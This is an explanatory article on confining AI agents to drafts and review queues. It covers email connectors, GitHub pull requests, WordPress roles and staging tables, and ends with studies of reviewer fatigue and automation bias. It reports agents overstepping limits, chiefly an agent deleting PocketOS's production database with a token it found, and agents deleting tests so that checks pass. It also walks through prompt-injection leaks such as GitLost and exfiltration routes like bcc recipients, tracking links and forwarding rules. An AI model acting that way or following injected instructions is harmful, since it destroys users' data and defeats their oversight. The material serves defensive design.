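In August 2026, Google's *Configure the Gmail MCP server* listed nine tools for connecting AI applications to Gmail. They included `create_draft`, but none could send mail. The access token nevertheless needed the `gmail.compose` scope, which also permits sending. The AI application held the token and attached it to each request, and the setup instructions also enabled the ordinary Gmail API for the same project. An agent that obtained the token could therefore probably have sent mail through that API.

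Withholding the send tool still helps. An agent that can only call the listed tools cannot take the token out of the application, and a hostile email cannot change that. The protection is weaker for a coding agent with a shell. A developer can test the protection by sending the intermediary a request for each forbidden operation without using a model, and by searching the agent's files and settings for the token.

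### What the vendors' connectors allow

A connector is the vendor's ready-made link between an assistant and another service. The Gmail connector for Claude, Anthropic's assistant, went from reading to sending within a year. In late 2025, Claude couldn't create or modify mail, according to Anthropic's *Using the Gmail and Google Calendar integrations*. By July 2026, it could save drafts but not send them, according to *How to Send and Manage Gmail Emails from Claude* (Dash, 2026). Dash, writing for a company that sells an alternative connector, called the draft-only version "practically useless". Anthropic added sending in August.

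The connector's tool list now includes `send_message`, `reply` and `forward` as well as `create_draft`. According to Anthropic's *Use Google Workspace connectors*, Claude asks for the user's approval by default each time before it sends, replies or forwards. On Team and Enterprise plans, the organisation's account owner decides whether members can let Claude send without asking each time. A company that relied on the earlier, draft-only version now has to check this setting, even if it changed nothing itself.

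A single help page is not a reliable guide to what has changed. In July, when Claude could already save drafts, another Anthropic page still described the connector as read-only. The application's list of tools is a better guide, and a harmless test message to one's own address is better still.

ChatGPT can send email through Gmail or Outlook. In TechRadar's *I sent an email without opening Gmail thanks to ChatGPT's new feature*, ChatGPT asked for permission first, and the reviewer had to click "Details" to see the exact email before he clicked "Allow". Administrators can choose when ChatGPT asks, and OpenAI lists "Never ask" as an option for some workspaces and apps. They can also switch off individual actions, and according to OpenAI's *Google app for ChatGPT data controls FAQ*, ChatGPT requests only the Google scopes that the remaining actions need. This works well for a read-only assistant.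 But if an administrator keeps an action that saves Gmail drafts, ChatGPT still needs a scope that allows sending, because Gmail has no scope for saving drafts alone.

Google has since added sending to its Gmail server too. Google's current setup page lists `send_message`, `reply` and `forward`, but the server holds sensitive actions until the user approves them. To get approval, the server has the AI application show the user a form and return her answer. This check is stronger than one that exists only in the application, since the server won't send without an answer. It still relies on the application to show the form accurately and not fill it in for her.

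For applications that can't display these approval forms, Google provides a second address that offers only the tools its default policy allows without approval. Sending requires approval, so this address should be close to a draft-only server. The developer would still need to check its tool list from time to time, because the agent's token still has the same permissions.

Work IQ is a family of Microsoft connectors. Microsoft's *Work IQ Mail reference (preview)* describes a mail server with a tool that creates drafts, and a list of the server's tools by the software company Toqan includes a separate one for sending. A developer can therefore give an agent the drafting tool and withhold the sending tool.

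The newer Work IQ server has ten general tools instead. According to Microsoft, the agent sends an email by calling `do_action` with the path `/me/sendMail`, and it uses the same tool for other actions in Microsoft 365. Removing `do_action` would stop the agent from sending mail this way, but it would also block those other actions. A rule that checks the path, like those in Progent, can block sending and leave the other actions available.

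| Connector | Can it send? | Default check | How an organisation can restrict it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude for Gmail | Yes | Claude asks before each message | Keep the approval requirement, or disable the connector |
| ChatGPT for Gmail or Outlook | Yes | ChatGPT asked in TechRadar's test; settings vary | Switch off actions, or require approval |
| Google's Gmail server | Yes | The server asks through the AI application | Set an approval policy, or use the address without approval forms |
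| Microsoft's Work IQ Mail | Yes, with a separate tool | Depends on the agent's software | Withhold the send tool from the agent, or block the whole server |
| Microsoft's general Work IQ server | Yes, with a general tool | Depends on the agent's software | Check the path of each request, or block the whole server |

Microsoft's *Work IQ MCP overview (preview)* says that when an administrator blocks a server, the block applies to every user and every agent. This would take drafting away from people who use it safely. A company that wants finer control can put its own gateway in front of a vendor's connector. SecureAuth's *Google Workspace* documentation describes a gateway that applies a policy rule to each tool and records every call. With such a gateway, the company could allow `create_draft` and refuse `send_message`, regardless of what Google or Anthropic adds later.

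The vendors now mostly let an assistant send a message once the user approves it. This is understandable for a general assistant, since many people want to finish an email without opening another window. But with an approval dialog, one careless click sends the message. A draft-only agent cannot send, so the user has to open her mailbox and send the message from there.

### Other ways to send

An agent without a send function can often still get a message to someone outside the company through another part of the same office suite, so the developer has to check every connector the agent uses.

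**Calendar invitations.** Adding an outside guest to a calendar event normally sends that person an invitation with the event's title and description. An attacker could ask the agent to create a meeting, put a password in the description and invite an address the attacker controls. Anthropic lists creating events and managing their attendees among Claude's capabilities, and on Microsoft's general server `create_entity` can create an event even if the developer has removed `do_action`. A drafting agent often needs to read the calendar to suggest a time, but it doesn't need to change it. Google's Workspace setup page includes scopes for viewing events and checking when people are free, which are enough for suggesting a time.

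**Forwarding rules.** A mail rule can forward messages as they arrive, so an agent that creates one may leak mail long after its task has ended. In Gmail, the scope `gmail.settings.basic` lets a program change settings and filters. Gmail forwards only to addresses already confirmed for the account, which makes an attack harder, but a filter can still hide messages from the user, such as a bank's warning. Google requires this scope only for the `create_filter` tool, so a developer can leave it out without affecting drafts. Outlook requires a separate permission for inbox rules, `MailboxSettings.ReadWrite`, which a drafting agent doesn't need either.

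**File sharing.** If the agent shares a document with an outside address, the recipient can open the whole file and usually gets a notice with a link. Claude's Drive connector can share files and asks for approval by default. ChatGPT can also share files, but OpenAI's *Google Drive app and setup in ChatGPT* says only that ChatGPT "may" ask for confirmation. When a reply needs a file, the agent can name it in the draft, and the user can share it when she sends the message.

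Google's tool reference for Google Chat lists a separate `send_message` tool, which posts to a conversation and remains available if the Gmail tool of the same name is removed. A chat room may include guests from other companies, and even a message to colleagues can spread a false instruction quickly. Posting has its own scope, `chat.messages.create`, so the developer can withhold that scope and still let the agent read the conversation.

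If a company has a script that sends every message in a "Ready" folder at noon, an agent that can save messages there can send mail even if it has no permission to send. The danger is easy to miss because the agent's permissions look correct and the script may belong to another department. The script should send only messages with a recorded approval, and the agent should have no access to the folder or the approval records.

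Administrators can only check automations they know about. Google says Workspace administrators can list the automations that employees have built and pause any of them or limit its access to data. The list won't include a script on someone's own computer. Before turning on a drafter, it is worth asking whoever manages the mail system what reads the Drafts folder and what happens to the messages there.

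An automation can also start the agent. OpenAI describes tasks that run when a new Gmail message arrives and its sender or subject meets certain conditions. An outsider who knows or guesses the required subject can then start the agent while the user is away. If the agent can only save drafts, the user will find an unexpected draft when she returns, but if someone has also let it send without asking, the message will already have been sent.

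### What a draft can hide

Even when only the user can send, she may miss a problem in a draft and send it anyway, because people don't always read drafts closely. In the most obvious attack, a stranger sends a reasonable-sounding question with hidden instructions for the agent to include the latest sales figures in its answer. The agent doesn't need to add a recipient, because the draft is a reply and is already addressed to the stranger.

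An added recipient is harder to see. Google's *MCP Tools Reference* shows that `create_draft` accepts main, cc and bcc recipients, and the other recipients can't see those on bcc. Mail programs often shorten or hide the recipient list in a reply, and a mistaken or hostile address may differ from the right one by a single letter. The added recipient can also read the original message, because the tool includes it in a draft reply.

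The intermediary can prevent this by choosing the recipients itself. It takes the original message's identifier from the agent, looks up the sender, and addresses the draft to that person, without letting the agent supply any address. A user who wants to copy in a colleague adds the name by hand. This is little extra work for ordinary replies, but the approach doesn't suit an agent that writes new messages.

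For those messages, Nylas recommends a list of approved addresses and domains, and says that most internal agents write to fewer than 20 addresses. It tells developers to check every recipient, including those copied or blind-copied, before a message goes out, but the sample code in its guide checks only the main recipients. A developer who copied that code unchanged would block a hostile address in the "to" field but let it through as a blind copy.

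The wrong attachment can do as much harm as the wrong recipient. A user who asks for "the contract" may get a draft email with another client's contract attached, or an earlier version with internal comments. The file's name is not much help, because in Google's format the agent supplies the name separately from the contents. According to Anthropic, Claude's Gmail connector can access details such as an attachment's name but can't read the file, so it can't check that it has picked the right one.

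Google's tool currently can't create drafts with attachments. This is inconvenient but a sensible default for a drafter. The user can open the file first and then attach it herself. She also needs to check any link to a shared file, because it may lead to a folder that contains much more than the document the recipient asked for.

Links in a draft can also leak data. A link might display the words "our price list" while its address contains a customer's account number and leads to an attacker's server. The server receives the number if the recipient clicks the link, or if the user clicks it to check it before sending. Images are worse because some mail programs load them automatically, so just opening the draft can leak the data.

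Google's tool also accepts two versions of a message, one in plain text and one in HTML, the format of web pages. Mail programs usually display the HTML, but some recipients read the plain text. If the agent writes the two versions separately, the user could check a harmless one while a recipient reads something else. The intermediary can prevent this by accepting only plain text from the agent. It should also print each web address in full, remove any extra text after it, and reject addresses that aren't on an approved list or in the original conversation.

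These checks can't verify that the reply is true or wise. Nylas concedes that an approved-recipient list doesn't detect a hostile message to a valid recipient. A draft that confirms a fraudster's new bank details to the company's own accounts department has a correct recipient and may contain no link or attachment. The user can catch it only by comparing the draft with what she knows about the supplier before she sends it.

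## Writing to a review queue instead of production

An agent that prepares changes to a website, a codebase or a database can put them in a review queue, much as a drafting agent leaves its replies for the user to send. Mistakes can do more harm here, because a change to a live system may affect thousands of customers at once.

Suppose a shop asks an agent to correct the delivery times on its website. The agent reads the current page and saves a new version in a review queue, where automatic checks look for problems such as broken links. An employee then compares the two versions. If the employee accepts the new one, a separate program copies it to the live site through an account the agent can't access. If the agent misreads the times, or a hostile web page leads it to promise free delivery, customers will see the error only if the employee accepts it.

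The queue limits the agent only if four conditions hold:

- The agent cannot accept its own changes.
- It cannot alter the queue's rules, such as the number of approvals a change needs.
- It cannot edit a change after someone has accepted it. Otherwise the employee could approve one version and the program could publish another.
- It has no other way to reach production.

A gap in the restrictions is easy to miss because an agent that is working normally will use the queue even if it could bypass it. To find gaps, a developer can try each forbidden step with the agent's credentials on a test copy of the system.

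### Code: pull requests and branch protection

Developers usually keep a program's files in a repository, which also records earlier versions. On GitHub, a site that hosts repositories, a developer can work in a branch, a separate line of changes that doesn't affect the main version. When the work is ready, she opens a pull request, which proposes merging her branch into the main one. Her colleagues can then see every changed line, comment, ask for corrections or approve the request.

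An agent needs write access to a repository's contents to create a branch, and that permission also covers the main branch. Gmail's drafting scope is too broad in the same way, but GitHub lets teams restrict changes to a chosen branch with branch protection rules. If the rules for the main branch require a pull request and at least one approval, GitHub will reject the agent's direct changes to it.

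GitHub doesn't let anyone approve their own pull request, but it identifies people only by their accounts. An agent with access to both its own account and its user's could open a pull request with one and approve it with the other. A separate setting controls whether automatic workflows can approve pull requests, and a team that relies on human review should leave it off.

By default, an approval stays valid when someone adds more changes to the branch. An agent could get approval for a harmless change and then add a harmful one. Teams that let agents submit code should turn on the branch protection option that cancels earlier approvals whenever the branch changes.

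Administrators can normally bypass these rules and can also rewrite them, so an agent should never use an administrator's account. A diagram in *Security Architecture*, GitHub's guide to its own system for running agents, shows the tools "update branch protection" and "delete repository" as blocked.

An agent can also weaken the checks from inside a pull request. If its code fails a test, it might delete the test, and the remaining tests will pass. A team can name owners for the folders that contain tests and workflow settings, and require an owner's approval for any change there. This takes more of the owners' time, but it means that someone who knows what the test was for reviews the change.

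In many teams, merging a pull request starts a program that puts the new version live within minutes. That program holds the credentials for the production server. If the agent can read those credentials, it can publish without a pull request.

### Web publishing: the Contributor role

WordPress gives each account a role. A Contributor can write posts and submit them for review but cannot publish them. An Editor can correct and publish the submitted posts. A site's owner can give the agent its own Contributor account. If the agent tries to publish a post, WordPress checks the account's role and blocks the request.

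The next role up, Author, allows users to publish their own posts, so an agent with that role can publish without review. Plugins can also change what each role may do, so the owner should test the agent's account by trying to publish something with it.

A Contributor can keep editing a post while it waits for review, so the agent could change the text after the editor has read it but before she publishes it. She can prevent this by making herself the post's author before she starts reading, because Contributors cannot edit other people's posts. Once she publishes the post, the agent cannot edit it, even as its author.

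A Contributor cannot upload images or edit the site's permanent pages, so the shop's agent could not directly propose a correction to the delivery page. It would have to submit the new text as a post for an editor to copy across. That is tolerable for an occasional correction, but a shop with hundreds of pages to maintain would do better to keep their text in a repository and use pull requests.

### Data: the staging table

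Suppose the shop also has an agent that reads suppliers' price lists and updates the shop's prices. The database administrator creates a staging table for proposed prices and gives the agent's account permission to add rows to it. The account can read the live price table but cannot write to it. A job running under another account checks the proposed rows and copies those that pass into the live table.

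The job can check that each product exists, that the currency is right and that no price has changed by more than, say, 20%. It can also stop if the agent has proposed far more changes than usual. The shop may publish small changes automatically if they pass these checks, and send only the exceptions to an employee. The checks will catch a price of zero, but not a wrong price that looks plausible. If such a mistake would be expensive, an employee should approve every batch.

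If the agent's account can only add rows, the agent cannot edit them, but it could still add more after an employee has looked at the batch. The job should therefore close each batch before the review and copy only the rows the employee saw.

The job should also use parameterised queries to copy the rows. Otherwise a supplier could hide a command in a product name, and the database would run it with the job's stronger permissions.

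A staging table stops being a queue if another program uses its contents. If the website shows prices from both tables, for example, customers will see the agent's proposals immediately. The table below shows how each of the three systems can meet the conditions for a working queue.

| Condition | Code on GitHub | Posts in WordPress | Prices in a database |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent cannot accept its own changes | Another account must approve the pull request | Contributors cannot publish | A job under another account copies the rows |
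| It cannot alter the rules | No administrator rights; owners approve changes to tests | No administrator rights | No access to the job or its checks |
| It cannot edit accepted changes | New changes cancel earlier approvals | The editor takes over the post before reading it | The job closes the batch before review |
| It has no other way in | No credentials for the production server | No second account and no access to the web server | No write access to the live table |

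### GitHub Agentic Workflows

In February 2026, GitHub began previewing a queue built for agents. With GitHub Agentic Workflows, a team writes a file describing a job in ordinary language, such as answering new issues, and an agent does the job whenever a chosen event occurs. The top of the file lists the event, what the agent may read and which kinds of change it may propose. A compiler turns the file into a workflow for GitHub Actions, which runs automated jobs for a repository. In the default strict mode, the compiler rejects any file that gives the agent itself permission to write.

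GitHub designed the system on the assumption that the agent may act against its owner. *Under the hood* (GitHub, 2026) says that GitHub expects an agent to try to read and write things it shouldn't, and to misuse the channels it is allowed to use.

**Reading.** The agent runs in a container, a closed-off part of the machine, and reads GitHub through a read-only server. A firewall limits it to approved internet domains. Other containers hold the access tokens for GitHub and the model's provider, to keep a misled agent from publishing them in a comment. GitHub concedes that keeping secrets from the agent makes it harder to give the agent everything it needs, because coding agents expect to use many of the machine's compilers and other programs. GitHub gives them a mostly read-only view of the machine's files and hides sensitive locations.

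The system also filters what the agent reads. In public repositories, it hides content by default unless the author is an owner, member or collaborator, or the team has approved the content. It cleans the text of the issue that started the workflow, for example by shortening very long text and removing links to unknown domains. It also turns HTML tags into ordinary text in parentheses, but in GitHub's own example, the words inside an HTML comment still reach the model, even though a web page doesn't display them. Microsoft (2026) found attackers hiding instructions in such comments in public repositories that use AI workflows from several vendors.

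To post a comment or open a pull request, the agent calls one of a set of tools called safe outputs. The tool records the request in a file without contacting GitHub, and the system processes the file after the agent has stopped running.

| Check | What it does |
|---|---|
| Type | Rejects kinds of change that the workflow's file doesn't allow |
| Number | Enforces a maximum, such as three pull requests in one run |
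| Content | Removes known secrets and unwanted patterns, such as certain web addresses |
| Threat detection | A second AI agent looks for leaked secrets and malicious code, then passes or fails the whole set |

If the proposals pass, separate jobs carry them out, each with only the permissions it needs. The job that posts comments can write to issues but not to code, while the job that opens pull requests can write to code and pull requests. An attacker who takes over the agent therefore never holds a token that can change the repository.

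The first three checks follow fixed rules, which hostile text cannot override. Threat detection is less dependable because the second agent normally uses the same AI engine as the first, with instructions to look for security problems, and reads output that an attacker may have influenced. It has no write access, so the worst it can do is approve something harmful. Teams can also add conventional scanners that search for passwords or risky code.

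Under this system, a pull request waits for someone to merge it, but a comment appears on GitHub once it passes the automatic checks. InfoQ (2026), a software news site, described all writes as "reviewable, and subject to approval before being applied", though the only approval a comment receives is from software.

### The leak through a public comment

In July 2026, Noma Security published a demonstration called GitLost, in which an agent of this kind copied a private file into a public comment. Noma's workflow ran whenever someone assigned an issue to a team member. According to InfoQ's *Indirect Prompt Injection Exploits GitHub's AI Agent to Leak Private Repository Data* (2026), the agent could read the issue, reply with a comment, and read other repositories in the same organisation, including private ones.

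The researchers opened an issue in a public repository that looked like a sales manager's note after a meeting. MCP Directory's *GitLost*, which reproduces the issue and the workflow's settings, shows that the issue contained three requests. One was to change the colour of the login page. Another asked what was in the public repository's README file, which holds a project's introductory notes. The last began with "Additionally" and asked for the README from a private repository. The agent answered all three in a public comment. The private file contained only a couple of words, but the agent could have copied a longer or more sensitive one in the same way.

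Noma says the word "Additionally" made the difference because it led the model "to reframe its output rather than refuse it". MCP Directory takes this to mean that the word got the request past the threat-detection agent. Noma's wording could equally mean that it kept the first agent from refusing. Either way, the checks failed to stop the comment.

The automated checks had little chance of blocking the comment. The agent stayed within the workflow file's limit of one comment, and the private text contained no password for a scanner to recognise. No fixed rule checked whether the words in a public comment had come from a private repository. GitHub had announced in March that it would add controls based on whether a repository is public or private. Such a control could have blocked this comment regardless of whether the request sounded suspicious.

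No human reviewed the comment either. SiliconANGLE's *‘GitLost’ vulnerability let GitHub’s AI workflows leak private repositories* (2026) notes that the agent acts on incoming issues without anyone signing off first. GitHub's design allows such a step, because a separate job posts the comment and can wait for a person. GitHub's reference pages list support for approval gates among the reasons for separating reading from writing. But a team that wants instant replies to issues would lose most of the benefit if each reply had to wait for an employee.

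Several developers objected that Noma had created the problem itself. The workflow's permissions covered only its own repository. The agent could read the private repository because the researchers had given it a separate token with wider access, which GitHub advises against. Expert Insights' *Researchers Trick Misconfigured GitHub AI Agent Into Leaking a Private Repo* (2026) likewise calls the workflow misconfigured. GitHub's security guide also warns that staging an agent's writes does not protect against wrongly allocated permissions.

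The objection is correct about the cause, and a token limited to one repository would have prevented the leak. But that doesn't make the demonstration unrealistic. One token for a whole organisation is more convenient than one for each repository, and MCP Directory reasonably suspects that some companies use an organisation-wide token without checking what it covers, though nobody has published a count.

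It is less clear how easily a stranger could have done the same. GitHub normally lets only people with some rights in a repository assign its issues, and the researchers assigned the issue themselves in the demonstration. A stranger would have to wait for a team member or an automatic rule to assign the issue. The filter on outside authors might also have hidden a stranger's issue from the agent's reading tools, although the workflow can pass the triggering issue's text to the agent separately.

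Noma told GitHub about the leak before publishing. It proposed a documentation note warning teams about sharing keys between repositories. According to The Next Web's *'GitLost'*, GitHub had not added the note when the story broke, and it did not answer questions from The Register, a technology news site. MCP Directory found no code fix or public statement in early July either. However, GitHub already advises giving each workflow access to as few repositories as possible, which addresses the cause.

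Noma recommends limiting what an agent may post publicly, especially in reply to issues, according to Swiss IT Magazine's *GitLost*. For a workflow that answers outsiders, the safest arrangement is a token that grants access only to the public repository. If the agent needs private material to write its answers, a person should approve each comment before it appears.

### When the queue itself has effects

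A pull request keeps an agent's change out of the main branch, but in a public repository anyone can read the proposed text as soon as the agent submits it. Closing the request afterwards doesn't take back what people have already read or copied.

Marco Milanta and Luca Beurer-Kellner demonstrated this in 2025 with GitHub's connector for AI assistants. They filed an issue in a public repository complaining that the project's author deserved more recognition. Willison's *GitHub MCP Exploited* recounts that the issue asked the assistant to read the notes in all the author's repositories and add a chapter about the author to the project's notes. An assistant asked to look through the open issues may follow these instructions. According to BeyondMachines, the assistant then published private information through a pull request in the public repository. A reviewer could have rejected the new chapter,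 but the information was already public.

An agent that reads private material should therefore submit its changes to a private queue. Restricting its token to a few repositories may not be enough. *Why You (Probably) Should Not Give Your Agent GitHub Access* warns that a token issued to a GitHub App, the usual way to connect other software to GitHub, doesn't restrict access to public repositories, so the agent could leak data through any of them. A personal access token can be worse, because it may let the agent create a new public repository and put the stolen data there. GitHub Agentic Workflows avoids this by keeping the token away from the agent.

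Opening a pull request can also run code. Many teams have GitHub Actions test every proposed change automatically, which means running the code before anyone reviews it. Some tests need secrets, such as a password for a database or a paid service. A misled agent could add a line to a test that reads the password and sends it to an attacker before a reviewer opens the pull request.

GitHub partially protects repositories against changes from strangers, who usually work in a fork (their own copy of the repository). In its introduction to GitHub Actions, GitHub explains that pull requests from forks are read-only by default. Their tests also normally run without the repository's secrets. But a company's own agent usually creates its branches inside the original repository, where these restrictions don't apply. The tests then run the agent's code with the same access as a colleague's, even if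 the agent wrote it because of instructions in a stranger's issue.

Agents can also be part of the test system. *GitInject* (2026), a study of prompt injection in automatic build and test pipelines, describes agents that review pull requests while holding the workflow's own token. They can run shell commands and, in some configurations, start further workflows. If one of those workflows has access to production, a proposed change may set off actions there. GitHub's *Security Best Practices* says that Agentic Workflows ignores pull requests from forks unless the team explicitly allows those forks.

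The safest approach is to test proposed changes without secrets or internet access, and to run the tests that need them only after someone has approved the code. The drawback is that the reviewer has less information and may approve a change that passes the basic tests but fails when it first contacts, for example, the real payment service. Using a test account with invented data before approval avoids much of this problem, since an attacker gains little by stealing its password.

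Other review queues can also have effects before anyone approves the change. Some hosting services build a preview of the website for every pull request. If the preview uses the live database, opening it may change real records. In WordPress, a post awaiting review is hidden from the public, but it can include an image from an outside address. Loading that image when an editor opens the post may leak data, as in the EchoLeak attack.

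Even harmless proposals take up reviewers' time, and a misled agent can submit hundreds of them. GitHub's cap on the number of proposals in each run stops one bad run from burying the pull requests that matter, though it doesn't filter them by quality.

### An agent with direct access to production

In April 2026, an AI agent that could change production without going through a review queue deleted the production database of PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental businesses. The agent was running in Cursor, a programming tool, with Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. It sent a single request to Railway, the company's hosting provider, which deleted both the database and the backups stored on the same volume (a virtual disk). PocketOS's founder, Jeremy Crane, who posts on X as lifeof_jer, described the incident there in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data.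 It Confessed in Writing* and wrote that the deletion took nine seconds.

Railway (2026) confirms the main facts. The agent had found a long-lived access token on a developer's machine, and the token covered the whole account. Crane says the company had created it for routine work on web domains and didn't know it could also delete volumes.

Someone who deleted a volume through Railway's website had 48 hours to undo the request, but a request through the API deleted the volume immediately and could not be undone. Mahmoud Abdelwahab acknowledges on Railway's blog that agents tend to use the API, so the 48-hour window didn't cover the deletions an agent was most likely to make.

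Afterwards, when questioned, the agent wrote what Crane calls a confession, listing the safety rules it had broken. This shows that the rules in its instructions had not stopped it. The confession is weak evidence of why the agent deleted the database, because the model may have made up a plausible explanation in response to the question.

The outage lasted 30 hours, according to Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds*. Crane initially believed the latest usable backup was three months old, but Railway later recovered the data, as Tom's Hardware reports. Railway has since given the programming interface the same 48-hour delay as the website, and said it would reconsider how finely customers can limit their tokens.

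The delay is a good safeguard, particularly for deletions, which few customers need to complete within two days. But it acts after the agent has made the change, so PocketOS's service would still have stopped when the database disappeared, and the company would have needed to notice the loss within 48 hours. With a review queue, the agent would have submitted the deletion as a proposal, and the database would have kept running while someone reviewed it.

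A queue would have helped only if the agent had been unable to find the token. Even if PocketOS had protected its main branch with every rule GitHub offers, the agent could still have deleted the database with one request to Railway. Before relying on a queue, a team should search the agent's machine for credentials that reach production and move them to an account the agent can't use. It should also keep at least one backup that none of the remaining credentials can delete.

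## What a human approval catches and what it misses

Drafts and review queues both depend on a person noticing faults before accepting the work. Reviewers miss faults because they have too little time, have already approved many similar items, or trust the machine that made the suggestion.

### The reviewer's time

Suppose a company's agents produce 120 drafts and proposed changes a day, and checking each one properly takes 6 minutes, for a total of 12 hours. If the company has only 8 reviewer-hours a day, its reviewers can properly check 80 items, which leaves 40 waiting each day and 200 after a five-day week. The reviewers could instead check all 120 by spending only 4 minutes on each.

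If 5% of the items are faulty, six faults arrive each day. Reviewers who catch 80% of them let 1.2 through, and reviewers who catch only 50% let 3 through. For *N* items with a fault rate *f* and a catch rate *c*, the number of faults that pass is

*N · f · (1 − c).*

Doubling the agents' output doubles this number even if the reviewers stay as careful as before. They will probably be less careful, because they have half as much time for each item. A company can count *N* from its logs, but it seldom knows *c*, since nobody records the faults that reviewers miss. It could estimate *c* by putting known faults in the queue and counting how many the reviewers reject, as long as something stops the ones they approve from going live.

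### A company that doubled its output

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) follows a software company through an increase of this kind. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling merged pull requests per engineer within a year with AI. The study covers 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026. By the end of that period, the average active developer was opening 2.09 times as many pull requests a month as in early 2025. The total number of pull requests rose to 3.1 times its earlier level, but the number of reviewers rose to only 1.5 times, so the load per reviewer doubled.

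| Measure | Before | At the end |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer per month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Median size of a pull request | 35 lines | 61 lines |
| Share with at least one human review | 89% | 68% |
| Share with a written comment from a human reviewer | About 39% | About 21% |
| Share with an automated review | About 19% | About 84% |

People reviewed more pull requests in total than before, but on these figures the number that no human reviewed still rose roughly ninefold. The median reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month, but approved without comment about twice as many as before. A silent approval leaves no evidence that anyone read the code, though it isn't necessarily careless, because a good change may need no comment.

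He et al. describe the merge and revert rates as stable. The merge rate drifted from 91% to 85%, but this is weak evidence about quality because the company had changed the review that decides what gets merged. Reverts, which undo an earlier change, are more informative. If weaker review had let through many serious faults that surfaced quickly, reverts should have become a larger share of all pull requests. Their share fell slightly instead, which is reasonable evidence against a sudden collapse in quality.

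The flat share of reverts is much weaker evidence that the missing reviews did no harm. The number of reverts per developer still rose 1.4 times, and developers repair many faults with a new change instead of a revert. Bug fixes per developer rose 2.6 times, faster than pull requests overall, although He and colleagues can't tell whether the bugs were in old code or new. Reverts also don't reflect security holes that nobody has found. The researchers had no data on incidents or on how hard the code had become to maintain.

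AI-written changes drew about 9% more human comments than other changes by the same developer in the same month, and took about 20% longer to go from first human review to merging. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites a larger analysis of 278,790 review conversations, in which AI-written code went through 11.8% more rounds of review. These comparisons show that people who review AI-written code often engage with it, but they don't show how much code goes unread.

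The company adopted AI enthusiastically and set no limit on its AI spending, so other firms may see smaller changes. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found that, in public repositories related to AI, about 80% of pull requests without signs of AI use had a human review, and the rate for AI-assisted ones was typically 8.1 percentage points lower. The gap disappeared when the analysis weighted the results by contributor, which suggests that a few very productive people account for much of it.

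### Approval fatigue

Coding agents often ask permission for each command, which can mean hundreds of requests a day. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the resulting approval fatigue, in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, approve 97% of its permission requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most commands are harmless and deserve approval, so that figure alone doesn't prove inattention. Users also reject 39% of the plans it shows them, so they are willing to refuse when they have something substantial to judge.

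Anthropic also ran an experiment with 1,053 paid professional testers, who knew they were in a study but not what it measured. During each session, one permission request showed a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

The testers worked in a test environment, and people may be more careful with their own code. Anthropic also published the result to support its decision to replace most permission requests with "auto mode", in which an automated classifier blocks risky actions. The classifier stopped 937 of the same commands, or 89.0%. The testers rejected only 6 that it allowed, so the two together would have stopped 943, or 89.6%. The human check added almost nothing for obviously dangerous commands in a long series of routine ones.

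Being careful with code doesn't seem to make people careful with permissions. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of those who said they carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% also said they often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the others, a difference that could easily be chance. Developers who had heard of a security or privacy problem involving agents were more likely to approve actions without close review, even after the researchers adjusted for how much they used agents.

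Developers who inspected diffs (the lines a change adds or removes) were less likely to approve actions without checking them for four of the seven types of action, including destructive commands. The survey relied on volunteers' accounts of their own behaviour, so it can't show that reading diffs made them more careful.

Approval requests are often uninformative. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that user review contributed to 105. In 80 reports, the user had set the agent to approve everything automatically, and in 31 the request didn't explain what the command would do. For example, a request to run `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but approving it lets the agent run whatever the script contains.

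Fatigue may also build up over months. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) compared the earlier and later reviews of 400 people who repeatedly reviewed agents' pull requests in open-source projects. Across 11,429 reviews, the approval rate rose from 30.1% to 36.8%. Between the first and last tenth of a person's reviews, inline comments fell by 22%. Approval of human-written pull requests fell over the same period, so the reviewers hadn't become more lenient in general.

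Yu and colleagues think habit under a growing workload best explains this, but they acknowledge that the agents' code may have improved, and they had no measure of its quality. Better code would also lead to more approvals and fewer comments, because reviewers would have less to comment on.

Software makers should be cautious about inferring trust from repeated approvals. In interviews and a survey for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), practitioners described clicking through familiar requests because they were tired or short of time. If a tool stops requiring approval after twenty quick clicks, it may be granting a permission the user never considered.

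### Automation bias

A rested reviewer with plenty of time can still accept a bad suggestion because of automation bias, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines as the tendency to rely too much on automated output and discount information that contradicts it. The strength of this bias seems to vary with the task, the interface and whether people are accountable for the result.

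*Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms, with suggestions they believed came from a new AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the share fell from 82.3% to 45.5%. The AI was simulated, so these figures don't predict error rates in a hospital, but they show that expertise reduces the bias towards accepting AI suggestions without removing it.

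*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports a similar result from a simulation with 223 health professionals. Correct AI advice made accurate decisions far more likely, while wrong advice made people less accurate than they were without help. The article adds that this automation bias grows as answers get harder to check, and that showing the AI's reasons doesn't reliably reduce it. A randomised study cited in *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* found that physicians using a language model also showed significant automation bias, even when the model was wrong.

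*A large language model for complex cardiology care* reports a trial in which oversight worked better. General cardiologists found clinically significant hallucinations in 6.5% of the responses from AMIE, a medical language model. When they oversaw its work, they usually identified the hallucinations, and the combined assessments contained fewer errors overall. Many of the hallucinations were mild, such as an assumption about the patient's sex, which a doctor can check against the patient's record.

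A reviewer needs something to check a draft reply against. If a supplier asks whether a price rise is acceptable, the draft should appear beside the supplier's message and the current contract. It may also help if the reviewer decides on her own answer before reading the agent's, and then compares the two. Deciding first takes longer, and is worth doing only when a wrong answer would be expensive.

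### What an approval has to cover

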